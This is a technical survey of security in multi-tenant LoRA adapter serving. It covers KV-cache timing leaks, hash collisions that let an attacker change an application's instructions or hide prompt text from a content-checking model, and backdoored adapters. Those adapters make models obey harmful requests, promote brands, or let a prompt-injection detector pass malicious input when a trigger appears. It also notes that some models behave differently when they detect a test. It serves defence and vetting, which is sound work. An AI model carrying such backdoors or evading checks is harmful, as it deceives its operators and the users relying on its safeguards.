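Addagada's system, KVGov, gives each tenant a secret salt. Addagada also proposes putting the salt after the text that everyone shares, such as an application's standard instructions. Based on the timing measurements, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are shared, and 63% if 1,500 are. vLLM's current salt option can't place the salt partway through a prompt.

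*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared but delays suspicious responses so that they look like cache misses. It monitors for users trying many different continuations of the same sensitive text. Once that activity passes a limit, it delays the entire response, not just the first token, while the GPU processes other requests. This reduced the success rate of three known attacks to nearly that of guessing. The server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with isolation.

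*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that an attacker can detect a cache hit even if the server delays the response so that it looks exactly like a miss. The hit saves GPU time, so every request waiting behind it finishes earlier, and the attacker can learn about the hit from those requests. On an idle vLLM server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

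Sun and Xiao measured the leak as an "advantage", the chance of correctly reporting that a text is cached minus the chance of reporting it falsely. An advantage of 0 means the attacker learns nothing, and 1 means the attacker is always right. On a server running at up to half its capacity with realistic traffic, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Direct timing was much weaker at that load, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. A busy server can therefore leak even when it appears safe in an ordinary timing test.

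They then examined the published defences:

| Defence | What it still reveals |
|---|---|
| Making the hit itself look like a miss | Advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang |
| CacheSolidarity, always on | 0.98 for the first hit between tenants |
| KVGov's random delays of about 20 milliseconds | Above 0.98 in most tests |
| KVGov's salt after the shared text | Whether someone has used that shared text |

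The result for random delays contradicts Addagada's simulation, in which the same amount of noise cut one attack's success from 100% to below 1%. The simulation included only the difference between a hit and a miss, whereas Sun and Xiao used timings from a real engine and included the requests behind the hit. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 required random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, which would cancel out the benefit of caching.

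If this analysis is right, CacheSolidarity has another weakness, because it is designed to switch on only when hits and misses have clearly different response times. On a moderately busy server, it could switch off while the other requests in the queue still reveal the hit. Sun and Xiao couldn't test this because the public code lacks this on-off switch.

They didn't test Mirage either, but it also lets other requests use the GPU time that a hit saves, so the same leak probably remains. Mirage deliberately leaves the first few attempts unprotected because it aims to stop attackers from reconstructing a long secret, but an attacker who wants to confirm one guess may need only one attempt.

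These attacks are less effective in some deployments. With four servers and routing that ignores the cache, a single attempt had an advantage of at most 0.11 for a 1,024-token text, because it usually reached the wrong server. False alarms also make positive results less reliable when most guesses are wrong. From their error rates at up to half capacity, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive result is correct at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is cached, but this lower bound falls to 14% if only one in 1,000 is. They did not take measurements on any commercial service.

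Sun and Xiao's broader argument doesn't depend on a particular attack. If a tenant gets faster answers because of text others have sent, the speed reveals information about that text. They prove that a tenant's benefit from text written by k other accounts is at most roughly k times the leakage the provider allows. If the provider allows no leakage, it can still save GPU work, but tenants can't get faster answers from one another's text.

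To hide hits completely, the server must release every response when it would have without sharing. It can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a margin to each step that might contain a hit. In one illustration, on a server constantly busy with new prompts, these margins used up the time saved by a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds and kept growing.

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for every group of users who trust one another. The provider often knows only the tenant's account, so the tenant's application must specify which end users or teams need separate salts. Giving each group its own salt also seems the best default for adapter servers, especially those with activated adapters.

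A tenant that needs stronger isolation could have its own machine. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system that puts one base model and one private adapter in an encrypted virtual machine. An 8-billion-weight model took about 11 seconds per request on a CPU, compared with 0.4 seconds on a GPU with similar protection. The tenant doesn't share an adapter cache with others, but the system's timing and network traffic can still reveal information to whoever runs the physical machine.

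### Different prompts with the same cache key

Salts and adapter IDs help only if different inputs produce different cache keys. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, NDSS 2026) found that several serving systems used hashes for which an attacker could find two inputs with the same hash value. The server then treated them as identical and reused the wrong cache.

In tests on vLLM, this let an attacker change the instructions that an application gives its model, which affected the answers given to everyone sharing the cache. The attacker could also hide part of a prompt from a model meant to check it for harmful content. Finding a match took about 30 minutes on two processor cores, and each successful attack cost less than a dollar.

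Wu and colleagues studied other kinds of cache too:

| Effect | Weakness | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions, or hidden text | Predictable text hash | A secure hash, or random values in the hash |
| An image-review bot misjudged a picture | The hash omitted some image details | Include those details in a standard format |
| Users could receive planted answers to similar questions | The cache matched questions by similarity | Better matching and an extra check by a language model |

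The third row concerns caches that store finished answers, not the KV cache. In tests, one such system, GPTCache, returned the planted answer in 75% of attempts.

The prefix-cache weakness affected vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI. SGLang's prefix cache didn't have it, although its image cache had a related problem. vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache adopted fixes from the study. vLLM has used SHA-256, a secure hash, by default since version 0.11. It still offers faster hashes, but according to its documentation, these could leak private information between tenants. A provider with several tenants should keep the default.

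### Does loading an adapter reveal that someone else uses it?

A request can start immediately if its adapter is already loaded, but otherwise has to wait for the adapter to load. A fast first response might therefore show that somebody has used the adapter recently. If the adapter's name identifies a customer or project, this could reveal when that customer or project is active.

Nobody appears to have measured this leak directly, so it remains an inference, but the basic mechanism is well established. In Li and colleagues' CARASERVE experiments, the server could not begin processing the prompt until the adapter had loaded, so the delay showed up in the time to the first token. Ni and colleagues reported that adapter loading took 45 milliseconds with vLLM, somewhat less than the 68 milliseconds that a 1,024-token cache hit saved in Sun and Xiao's tests. An attacker might be able to detect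 the loading delay on a quiet server.

Several things could hide the signal. A popular adapter may stay in memory all day, so a tenant who finds it there learns little about any one customer. Queues also add delays, which could mask the loading delay. A server may also load adapters before anyone asks for them. Ni and colleagues' system does this, and it cut the loading delay to 8 milliseconds. In the image service that Zhang and colleagues studied, loading takes several seconds, but they note that the server could do it during the early stages of making an image, so the user might notice no loading delay.

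An attacker would normally need permission to request the adapter, or a router that selects it for them. Preventing tenants from using one another's private adapters would therefore remove the most direct version of this leak. A tenant might still learn from its own adapter that other tenants are active, though not which ones. If its adapter was in memory a minute ago and now has to load again, other tenants' adapters have probably taken its place. Reserving memory for each tenant's adapters would prevent this.

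### When active adapters outnumber GPU slots

Most servers reserve GPU space for a fixed number of adapters, and performance can fall abruptly when tenants use even one more. Suppose a server has eight slots and removes the least recently used adapter when it needs space. If requests rotate strictly through eight adapters, all of them stay in memory after the first round. With a ninth adapter in the rotation, the server removes each adapter just before its next request, so every request has to wait for a load.

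Real traffic is less regular, but *CLIMB*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, reports a similar collapse. Once there were more active adapters than slots, loading adapters interrupted the work that all the requests shared. The slowest 1% of high-priority requests waited at least 38.7 seconds for a first token.

Their system, CLIMB, keeps requests for absent adapters in a queue outside the engine. It admits high-priority requests first and takes turns among the rest. With CLIMB, the 38.7-second figure fell to 13.1 seconds while the server handled the same number of requests. High-priority requests then spent about 0.13 seconds in the engine, so nearly all the remaining delay was spent in the outside queue. According to Kliukovkin's survey, the main test used eight adapters with artificial weights, so it is uncertain how much a large commercial service would benefit.

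CLIMB protects important traffic but doesn't guarantee each tenant a fair share. A tenant with many adapters could still occupy most of the slots, deliberately or not. A limit on requests per second might not prevent this, because a tenant can keep 20 adapters active by sending just one request per second to each.

A better quota limits how many different adapters each tenant can have active at once. With eight slots and four tenants, a limit of two each would keep the total within eight. With more tenants than slots, the provider has to make some requests wait or add servers. SGLang lets an operator pin an adapter in memory. This protects its owner from other tenants but leaves less room for everyone else, so a pinned adapter should count towards its owner's quota.

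Kliukovkin found that none of the 62 surveyed systems isolates tenants' performance from one another. The closest is HALO, which schedules several adapter services according to their response-time targets.

### High-rank adapters and slower neighbours

A tenant can also slow others down with a single large adapter, as Jaiswal and colleagues found when they ran rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together. Even when run alone, the rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as the rank-8 adapter to process a 2,000-token prompt. Spreading the model over eight GPUs reduced the difference to 20% for a model with 7 billion weights, but the difference was 45% for one with 70 billion.

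Jaiswal and colleagues reduce the problem by placing adapters of similar rank on the same servers. Their system, LoRAServe, also accounts for how many requests each adapter receives and moves adapters when demand changes. In tests based on company traffic, it handled up to twice as many requests as existing systems and needed up to 50% fewer GPUs to meet the same response-time target. Regular moves matter because demand can change suddenly. For example, traffic to one of the company's five busiest adapters was steady for most of a week and then rose sharply.

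A simpler measure is to limit the rank of the adapters that a server accepts, which vLLM supports. In Kliukovkin's census of public adapters, 92.6% had rank 8, 16, 32 or 64. A provider could therefore set the limit at 64, still accept the great majority of adapters, and put those with higher ranks on separate servers.

A limit on each adapter's rank may not be enough, because researchers disagree about what determines the delay. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute it mainly to the highest rank in the batch. Li and colleagues found that, for one widely used GPU routine, the delay grew with the sum of the ranks. If the sum matters, many medium-rank adapters could cause as much delay as one high-rank adapter, so the provider should also limit the total rank in a batch.

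### CVE-2026-10300: a request that can stop SGLang

GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a flaw in how SGLang handles the adapter field of a request. Certain input can fail an assertion, an internal check that stops the program when something is wrong. A remote attacker without an account could use this to disrupt the service. The advisory rates the flaw only 3.7 out of 10 because it is hard to exploit and has a limited effect, but a working exploit is public.

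The advisory lists SGLang versions up to 0.5.10.post1 as affected. A proposed fix was still waiting for the project's approval when GitLab generated the page on August 16, 2026. SGLang has released newer versions, but a higher version number alone doesn't mean that a release includes the fix.

Limits on rank or on the number of active adapters don't address this flaw, because the danger comes from a request's content, not its size or frequency. A front end could reduce the risk by replacing the value in the client's adapter field with one from its own list. The provider can also divide tenants among independent server processes, so that a crash affects only some tenants.

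## How can a provider vet adapters before admitting them?

A provider can use simple checks to catch some bad adapters, such as those trained for a different base model or stored in a file format that can run code. Backdoors are much harder to find. Published tests catch most of them in small experiments, but the results depend on the base model and on how well the provider guesses what might trigger them.

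Vetting should look for four problems in each adapter:

- a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the adapter misbehave
- weaker refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the author intended this
- a false description, such as the wrong base model or a skill the adapter lacks
- a file that runs program code when the server opens it.

Even perfect tests of single adapters would miss pairs like Ding's, which are harmful only in combination.

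### Backdoored adapters still do their advertised job

Testing an adapter on its advertised task usually fails to reveal a backdoor. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of a study later renamed LoRATK, gave an early demonstration. One of its backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, compared with 0% for the clean adapter. Yet the model solved 19.4% of the problems in a programming test with the backdoored adapter, compared with 19.8% with the clean one and 17.4% with no adapter.

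Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found the same pattern in an adapter that detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an application's instructions. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546, using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The adapter labelled every malicious test prompt as harmless when the trigger phrase was present. Without the trigger, it classified 95.7% of the test prompts correctly, the same share as a clean adapter.

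Using a larger model did not prevent the attack. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 15 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 96%. Lowering the adapter's rank helped a little on the smaller model, where 25 examples produced a success rate of 53% at rank 8, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But the median public adapter has rank 16, so a rank limit low enough to help would exclude many of the adapters customers want to upload.

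An adapter can also weaken a model's refusals without containing a trigger or having a malicious author. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that training on entirely harmless examples can damage the refusals of an instruction-tuned model. A provider should therefore test every new adapter, even one from a trusted customer, by sending the same harmful requests to the base model with and without it and comparing the responses. This simple test won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the requests happens to contain the trigger.

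### Signatures, hashes and file formats

Provenance checks establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. If an author signs an adapter with a private key, the provider can confirm that the file came from the holder of that key. The provider can also record the file's hash, which changes if the contents do. These checks stop a third party from swapping the file, but they don't detect a backdoor that the author added before signing.

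Adapters in older `.bin` files usually rely on pickle, the format involved in SGLang's code-execution flaw. Opening such a file can run commands on the server before any behavioural test begins. A provider can avoid this problem by accepting only safetensors files, which store just numbers and simple descriptions of them. If a customer has only the older format, the provider can ask for a converted copy or convert the file on an isolated machine. The numbers in a safetensors file can still encode a backdoor.

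### What an audit of public adapters found

Aharon and colleagues designed two quick checks for adapters they planned to merge. The first requires the base model named in the adapter's configuration file to match exactly the one the provider will use. The second measures the total size of the adapter's corrections, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of every number in them. An adapter fails if this size is below 1.0, because it then barely changes the model.

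They applied both checks to 80 adapters found by searching Hugging Face for two popular models:

| Base model searched for | Files that loaded | Different base model | Almost no effect | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 of 40 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 27 of 40 | 26 | 1 | 0 |

The published counts don't show why the other four Llama adapters failed. Searches for three more models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, gave similar pass rates of 7.5% to 12.5%.

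Given these figures, a provider that lets customers pick adapters by searching for a model's name should expect many mismatches. The figures don't show that more than 90% of public adapters are defective, because most of the Mistral adapters were for earlier versions of the model and may work well with those versions. The sample also came from Hugging Face's search results, which favour some adapters over others.

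Some adapter descriptions were wrong. The page for the mislabelled adapter that worsened one of the merges by Aharon and colleagues described it as compatible with Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3. Another adapter, supposedly for code, had a total size of only 0.02 and barely changed the model's answers.

They also compared the model's output with and without each adapter on ten prompts. This test identified the adapter that did nothing, because the most likely next token stayed the same for all ten. It didn't flag the adapter for the wrong base model, which left that token unchanged for eight prompts, while an acceptable mathematics adapter left it unchanged for only six. Reading one line of the configuration file was a more useful way to detect the wrong base model.

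Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that an adapter has its advertised skill. The code adapter that passed both checks solved 59.8% of the HumanEval programming problems when used alone, compared with 62.8% for the base model, though a gap that small could be due to chance. A dishonest author can also write any base model's name in the configuration file. Aharon and colleagues state that their checks don't detect backdoors.

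### Probing for hidden triggers

A behavioural probe tries many possible triggers to see whether any of them changes the adapter's answers. Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of 60 malicious prompts and counted how often the adapter wrongly called a prompt harmless. The test requires 1,260 one-word answers per adapter, which a GPU can produce quickly.

Two numbers summarise the results. The mean is the average error rate over all the phrases, and the gap is the highest error rate minus that mean:

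| Adapter | Highest error rate | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Weak backdoor (20 poisoned examples) | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Strong backdoor (50 poisoned examples) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

A weak backdoor responds to very few phrases, so it is detectable mainly from the gap. A strong backdoor also responds to phrases that resemble its trigger, which raises the mean and lets the provider find it without guessing the exact trigger.

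Lelle tested the method on 30 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones. The probe detected all 30 when its phrases included the trigger or similar phrases. Without any similar phrases, it detected 25 using the gap and 26 using the mean. The adapters it missed all had weak backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

Results were worse for a second trigger, made of common words. When the probe included no similar phrases, the gap couldn't distinguish three backdoored adapters from a clean one, and the mean clearly flagged only two of the three. Which phrases count as similar also varies between models. After training on the same poisoned examples, a Llama model responded to a different part of the trigger than Qwen did. A provider therefore needs a broad set of phrases and can't easily tell what it has left out.

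The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of those four could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same population would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. In the experiment with the second trigger, a clean adapter scored 0.031 for the gap, above the original threshold of 0.025, although that probe used more phrases. A provider would need many more clean adapters to set a usable threshold.

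This adapter is also easier to vet because it can give only two answers, so the provider knows what an error looks like. An adapter for general conversation could misbehave in many more ways. A provider could still test whether adding the phrases to harmful requests stops the adapter from refusing them, but that wouldn't reveal a backdoor that promotes a brand, like the one in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

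### Scanning the weights

A provider can scan an adapter's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model, so it doesn't need to guess which input triggers the backdoor. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also supports scanning because some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a behavioural probe might miss a malicious adapter's backdoor.

Lelle measured how much an adapter changed each of 196 matrices, adjusting for the matrix's dimensions. The standard deviation of these measurements shows how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes. On the small Qwen model, this statistic separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the clean ones, including those the probes had missed. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

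The same statistic failed on the larger Qwen model, where the two ranges overlapped almost completely (figures in hundred-thousandths):

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 |

On the larger model, the random numbers that training starts from affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried caught only 9 of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. The behavioural probe did better. With the threshold from the small model, it flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on the larger one.

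The right threshold for the weight scan also depends on adapter rank. With the threshold for rank 16, the scan missed all three backdoored rank-8 adapters and flagged every rank-32 adapter, including the three clean ones. A provider would have to calibrate the scan for each combination of base model and rank.

Real uploads would probably be harder to scan than these. Lelle trained all the adapters for one task with nearly identical settings, and in the small model the backdoors enlarged the corrections by an average of at most about 3% for any type of matrix. In the audit by Aharon and colleagues, the total size of four acceptable adapters ranged from 1.07 to 16.62. Variation that large could easily hide a change of a few per cent.

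Researchers also disagree about what to look for. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports that backdoored adapters concentrate more of their correction in a few directions. It tested three small models, with 400 clean adapters for each. Lelle found that most measures of concentration did little better than chance, although one related measure worked fairly well on the small Qwen model. The two studies may have measured different things, because the first examined only the attention matrices and Lelle found the largest changes in the feed-forward matrices.

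### Can a provider repair a suspicious adapter?

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to suppress a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The method uses the model's refusal direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further than one clean adapter did.

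The patch pushes the model back towards refusing. At each of the last eight layers, the server changes the hidden state h to

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. The patch doesn't change the adapter file, so the backdoor returns if someone loads the adapter without the patch. On a shared server, the engine would have to apply each patch only to requests for the matching adapter.

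Huo and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor on the instruction-tuned versions of three models. In each case, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The adapters' ordinary job was school mathematics, and the table gives averages over the five backdoors:

| Base model | Attack success, unpatched | Attack success, patched | Maths accuracy, unpatched | Maths accuracy, patched |
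|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

Three older repair methods barely helped, leaving the average success rate on Llama-3-8B between 74.6% and 80.2%. Making the patch took only about 15 seconds for that model. But the patch worked less well on adapters for commonsense questions, where it lowered the success rate on Mistral only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

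The patch's effect depends heavily on which layers it changes and how strongly. Against one backdoor on Llama-3-8B, stronger settings cut the attack success rate to 10.1% but lowered mathematics accuracy to 66.3%. Applying the patch to the early layers instead of the last eight reduced accuracy to zero and raised the attack success rate to 100%.

Huo and colleagues then trained backdoored adapters to resist the patch. Before patching, these succeeded about as often as ordinary ones, at 79% on average. The patch reduced their success rate to 62%, compared with 35% for ordinary backdoors in the same experiment. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore remove most of its benefit.

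Even without such an attacker, a patched adapter that still gives harmful answers to 39% of triggered requests isn't safe enough to admit. A provider that suspects a backdoor should reject the adapter. The patch makes more sense as an extra precaution for adapters that have passed every other check, if the provider can accept a small loss of accuracy. Because the patch targets refusals, it may have no effect on a backdoor that makes a classifier mislabel text.

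A provider can also monitor an adapter after admitting it. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that checks the output of the A matrix at about 5% of the places where an adapter changes the model, and rejects a request if the activity is unusually concentrated in a few values. This could catch a trigger that no probe had tried, but *LoRAScan* acknowledges that attackers might train adapters to avoid such spikes. Neither its evaluation nor Lelle's appears to include an attacker who has adapted to the detector, so the figures for *LoRA-Patch* are the best available indication of how much such an attacker may weaken a defence.

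### Does the server run what the provider tested?

A vetting result applies only to the configuration the provider tested. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an adapter can pass an audit at full precision and misbehave once the provider quantizes the base model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The provider should therefore test at the precision it will use in service, and repeat the tests whenever the precision changes.

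Other settings, including the chat format and the adapter's strength, need to match too. When Aharon and colleagues ran a programming test on Mistral, the base model scored 4.3% instead of its published figure of about 30%, apparently because the testing software didn't use the model's chat format. A similar mistake in a safety test could make an adapter look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

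The server must also load the same files the provider examined. Operators can pin a model to a particular revision of its repository, so that later uploads don't affect it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), the official record of a flaw in vLLM, confirms that pinned deployments could load unpinned code and weights, and rates the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the pin didn't apply consistently to every file, so a server could load some code, image-processing files or weights in subfolders from the repository's default revision instead. vLLM 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

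INCIBE's list of affected files doesn't include LoRA adapters, so it is unclear whether the flaw changed which adapter a server loaded. But it could have changed the model the adapter runs on, which would also undermine the test results. A provider can protect itself by keeping its own copy of every file it has tested, recording the hashes, and letting the server load only those copies. Aharon and colleagues published the beginning of each adapter's hash so others could confirm they had the same file.

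The provider needs to vet every new version of an adapter, including one that replaces the old weights under the same name. This is hard when a training program updates the adapter every few minutes. The provider could run such an adapter on a separate server, available only to the tenant who is training it, and vet the final version before offering it to anyone else.

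## How can access rules limit the adapters a request may reach?

Before routing a request, a server can identify the caller, use its access rules to look up which adapters that caller may use, and let the router choose only among those. No wording of the prompt can then select a forbidden adapter. But this depends on a reliable identity check, and it fails if callers can reach the model server without going through that check.

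### Permission before routing

Suppose the router gives every adapter a score for the current request. A server that decides permission first applies a simple rule:

chosen adapter = the highest-scoring adapter that this caller may use

If no permitted adapter suits the request, the server can use the base model alone.

Alternatively, the server could score the whole library, pick the best match and then check whether the caller may use it. Forbidden adapters still don't run, but the result depends on adapters the caller may not know about.

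For example, a company might have an adapter trained on confidential plans to buy a rival. An employee without access asks about one rival after another. If the server picks the confidential adapter for one of these questions and then refuses to answer, the refusal suggests which company is the target. If the server checks permissions before routing, the router never considers that adapter, so the employee gets the same answers whether or not it exists.

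Dropping the forbidden adapter silently is less obvious but can still reveal something. Suppose the acquisition adapter scores 0.9 for a question, the finance adapter 0.7 and the legal adapter 0.6, and the employee may use only the last two:

| Order | Adapters that run if the router picks one | If it picks two |
|---|---|---|
| Permission first | Finance | Finance and legal |
| Filter afterwards | None | Finance |

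An employee who usually gets detailed answers about finance might notice vague answers to certain questions. These leaks are inferred from the order of the two steps, not drawn from reported attacks.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

Some researchers have instead trained the language model to apply the access rule. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models that made the access decision while generating their answers were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the other versions, and they refused more users who were entitled to an answer. A lookup outside the model gives the same result however the user phrases the question, though it can also contain mistakes.

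In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) put a secret key at the start of the prompt. A trained gate reads only that position to select an adapter, so text later in the prompt can't affect the selection. Users with a valid key get the adapter that can reveal private data, and everyone else gets one trained to hide it. The gate selected the correct adapter every time in their tests.

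Anyone who obtains the key gets the same access as its owner. The organisation then has to replace the key and retrain the gate, although it can keep the adapters. A server that looks up permissions by account can change the account's permissions instead.

### AdapterSwap: separate adapters for separately protected data

Access rules can protect confidential knowledge only if that knowledge stays in restricted adapters. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the training data by who may see it and trains a separate adapter on each part.

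In one example, a cardiologist and a member of the finance office at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist can use adapters trained on appointment notes and patient records, so the answer can draw on what patients paid. The finance office's answer draws on payroll and supply costs, but not patient data.

AdapterSwap's router converts a question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks the adapters by how well the embedding matches samples of their data. In the paper's method, the server prevents restricted adapters from being selected, although the introduction describes filtering adapters after selection.

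To test this, Fleshman and colleagues treated 21 websites as separately protected domains and trained an adapter for each. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Base model | With access | Without access | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
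| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The first two columns compare a router that could choose any adapter with one that couldn't choose the adapter trained on the document's website. The last two come from a separate deletion test, in which Fleshman and colleagues retrained the affected adapter without the deleted documents. The "before" figures are lower than those for users with access because the deletion test always used the correct adapter, whereas the router chose it only 69% to 81% of the time.

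Retraining one adapter was up to 80 times as efficient as retraining on the whole dataset. Smaller partitions reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but require more adapters. The provider also has to remove old copies of the adapter and any merged version that includes it, and should refit the router because AdapterSwap fits it to samples from every partition.

These results show that the model loses most of its ability to predict the restricted text, but nobody tried to extract any of it. An average can also hide a few documents that remain memorized. Some of the increase without access may come from using the wrong adapter, which can make predictions worse than the base model's. Some of these public web pages may also have been in the base models' original training data, and deleting an adapter doesn't remove what a base model learned from them.

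The stronger argument for AdapterSwap is that an adapter can't reveal documents that weren't used to train it, provided that the data was divided correctly and the base model doesn't contain them.

### How can a provider test the separation?

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) define access control as correct if every answer uses only weights that were trained on data the user may see or that don't depend on any protected data. They prove that their designs satisfy this definition, assuming that users can't tamper with their credentials.

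An implementation can still contain mistakes, so they also propose an audit:

1. The auditor logs in as a user with access to one domain and asks a question about it.
2. The auditor logs in as a user with access only to other domains and asks the same question.
3. The server passes if the first answer is better than the second by at least a chosen amount.

The access advantage is the average difference, and it can be measured in two ways. The utility gap compares answer quality, such as accuracy. The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular text. An auditor activates one domain's adapter and tries to tell that domain's training examples from another's. Success here shows that the adapter has learned its own domain's data and not the other's, although it would normally be a sign of poor privacy.

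Jayaraman and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. When each user could access one domain, the accuracy gap reached about 50 percentage points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions they divided into ten subjects. The gap was close to zero on PubMedQA, a medical dataset, because its ten domains were groups of similar questions. The auditor could still distinguish the PubMedQA domains. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its scores for Llama ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the technique. Every score on the other four datasets was at least 0.93.

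Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. The table shows results for Llama on SimpleQA when each user could access two domains:

| How the server combines the domains | Accuracy gap | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Run both adapters and average their effects | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Merge the two adapters in advance | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Train a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 | 0.97 |

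The distinguishability scores come from one of the five techniques. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains works best, but ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, so a provider could practically do this only for the combinations its users need.

The first two methods have small gaps because interference made the permitted answers worse, not because unauthorised users learned more. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that access control works if the accuracy gap is above 0.2. Both methods would fail that test on this dataset, even though they used the correct adapters, so a provider should investigate a small gap before concluding that data has leaked.

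High scores can also be misleading. Suppose 1% of the finance department's records ended up in the engineering adapter's training data by mistake. The average difference between the adapters would hardly change, but engineers might be able to retrieve those records. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their index is only as good as the best available membership inference technique. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) merged only the adapters each user was authorised to use, but concluded that this doesn't guarantee privacy.

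The audit is therefore most useful for finding large faults, such as a server that ignores the caller's permissions. To look for smaller leaks, a provider could add a unique made-up record to each domain's training data and check whether users without access can retrieve it.

### IBM's secure-inference: Alice and Charlie

IBM researchers' secure-inference project adds access rules to llm-d, an open-source system for running language models on clusters of machines. Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues demonstrate it in *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, using two invented employees on a technical support team.

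Alice, a systems engineer, is allowed to use adapters for IBM's z17 mainframe and its Power servers. Charlie, a database and storage expert, is allowed to use an adapter for FlashSystem storage. Both are allowed to use the base model, a small Llama model with about a billion weights.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The gateway, the cluster's entry point for requests, passes the request to an authorization filter.
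2. The filter checks the signature on the caller's token and looks up attributes such as role and department.
3. A policy engine applies the access rules to those attributes.
4. If the request asks for automatic selection, another program compares the prompt with the adapters' descriptions.
5. A routing component puts the selected adapter's name in the request and forwards it to vLLM.

When Alice asks about the z17, the system selects the z17 adapter, but when Charlie asks, the base model answers. The response always gives the base model's name, so neither employee can tell from that name which adapter, if any, ran.

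According to the tutorial, in step 4 the system considers only adapters the user may use. A companion post, *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues), also puts the policy check before the matching. But the tutorial's description of the components leaves the order unclear, and Charlie's z17 question doesn't show which comes first. He could get the base model because no permitted adapter matched, or because the system matched the z17 adapter and then blocked it.

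A better test would be for Charlie to ask how to connect FlashSystem storage to a z17. If the z17 adapter is the best match and the FlashSystem adapter is the second best, a system that checks permissions before matching should use the FlashSystem adapter. A system that filters after matching would probably fall back to the base model.

The rules allow or block access to whole adapters, which can be too coarse. The companion post gives the example of a product roadmap, where a partner should learn only the planned release dates and headline scope, while an executive should see all the details. A single roadmap adapter can't enforce that difference, so the company would have to train separate adapters on data prepared for each level of access.

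### What if a caller reaches the model server directly?

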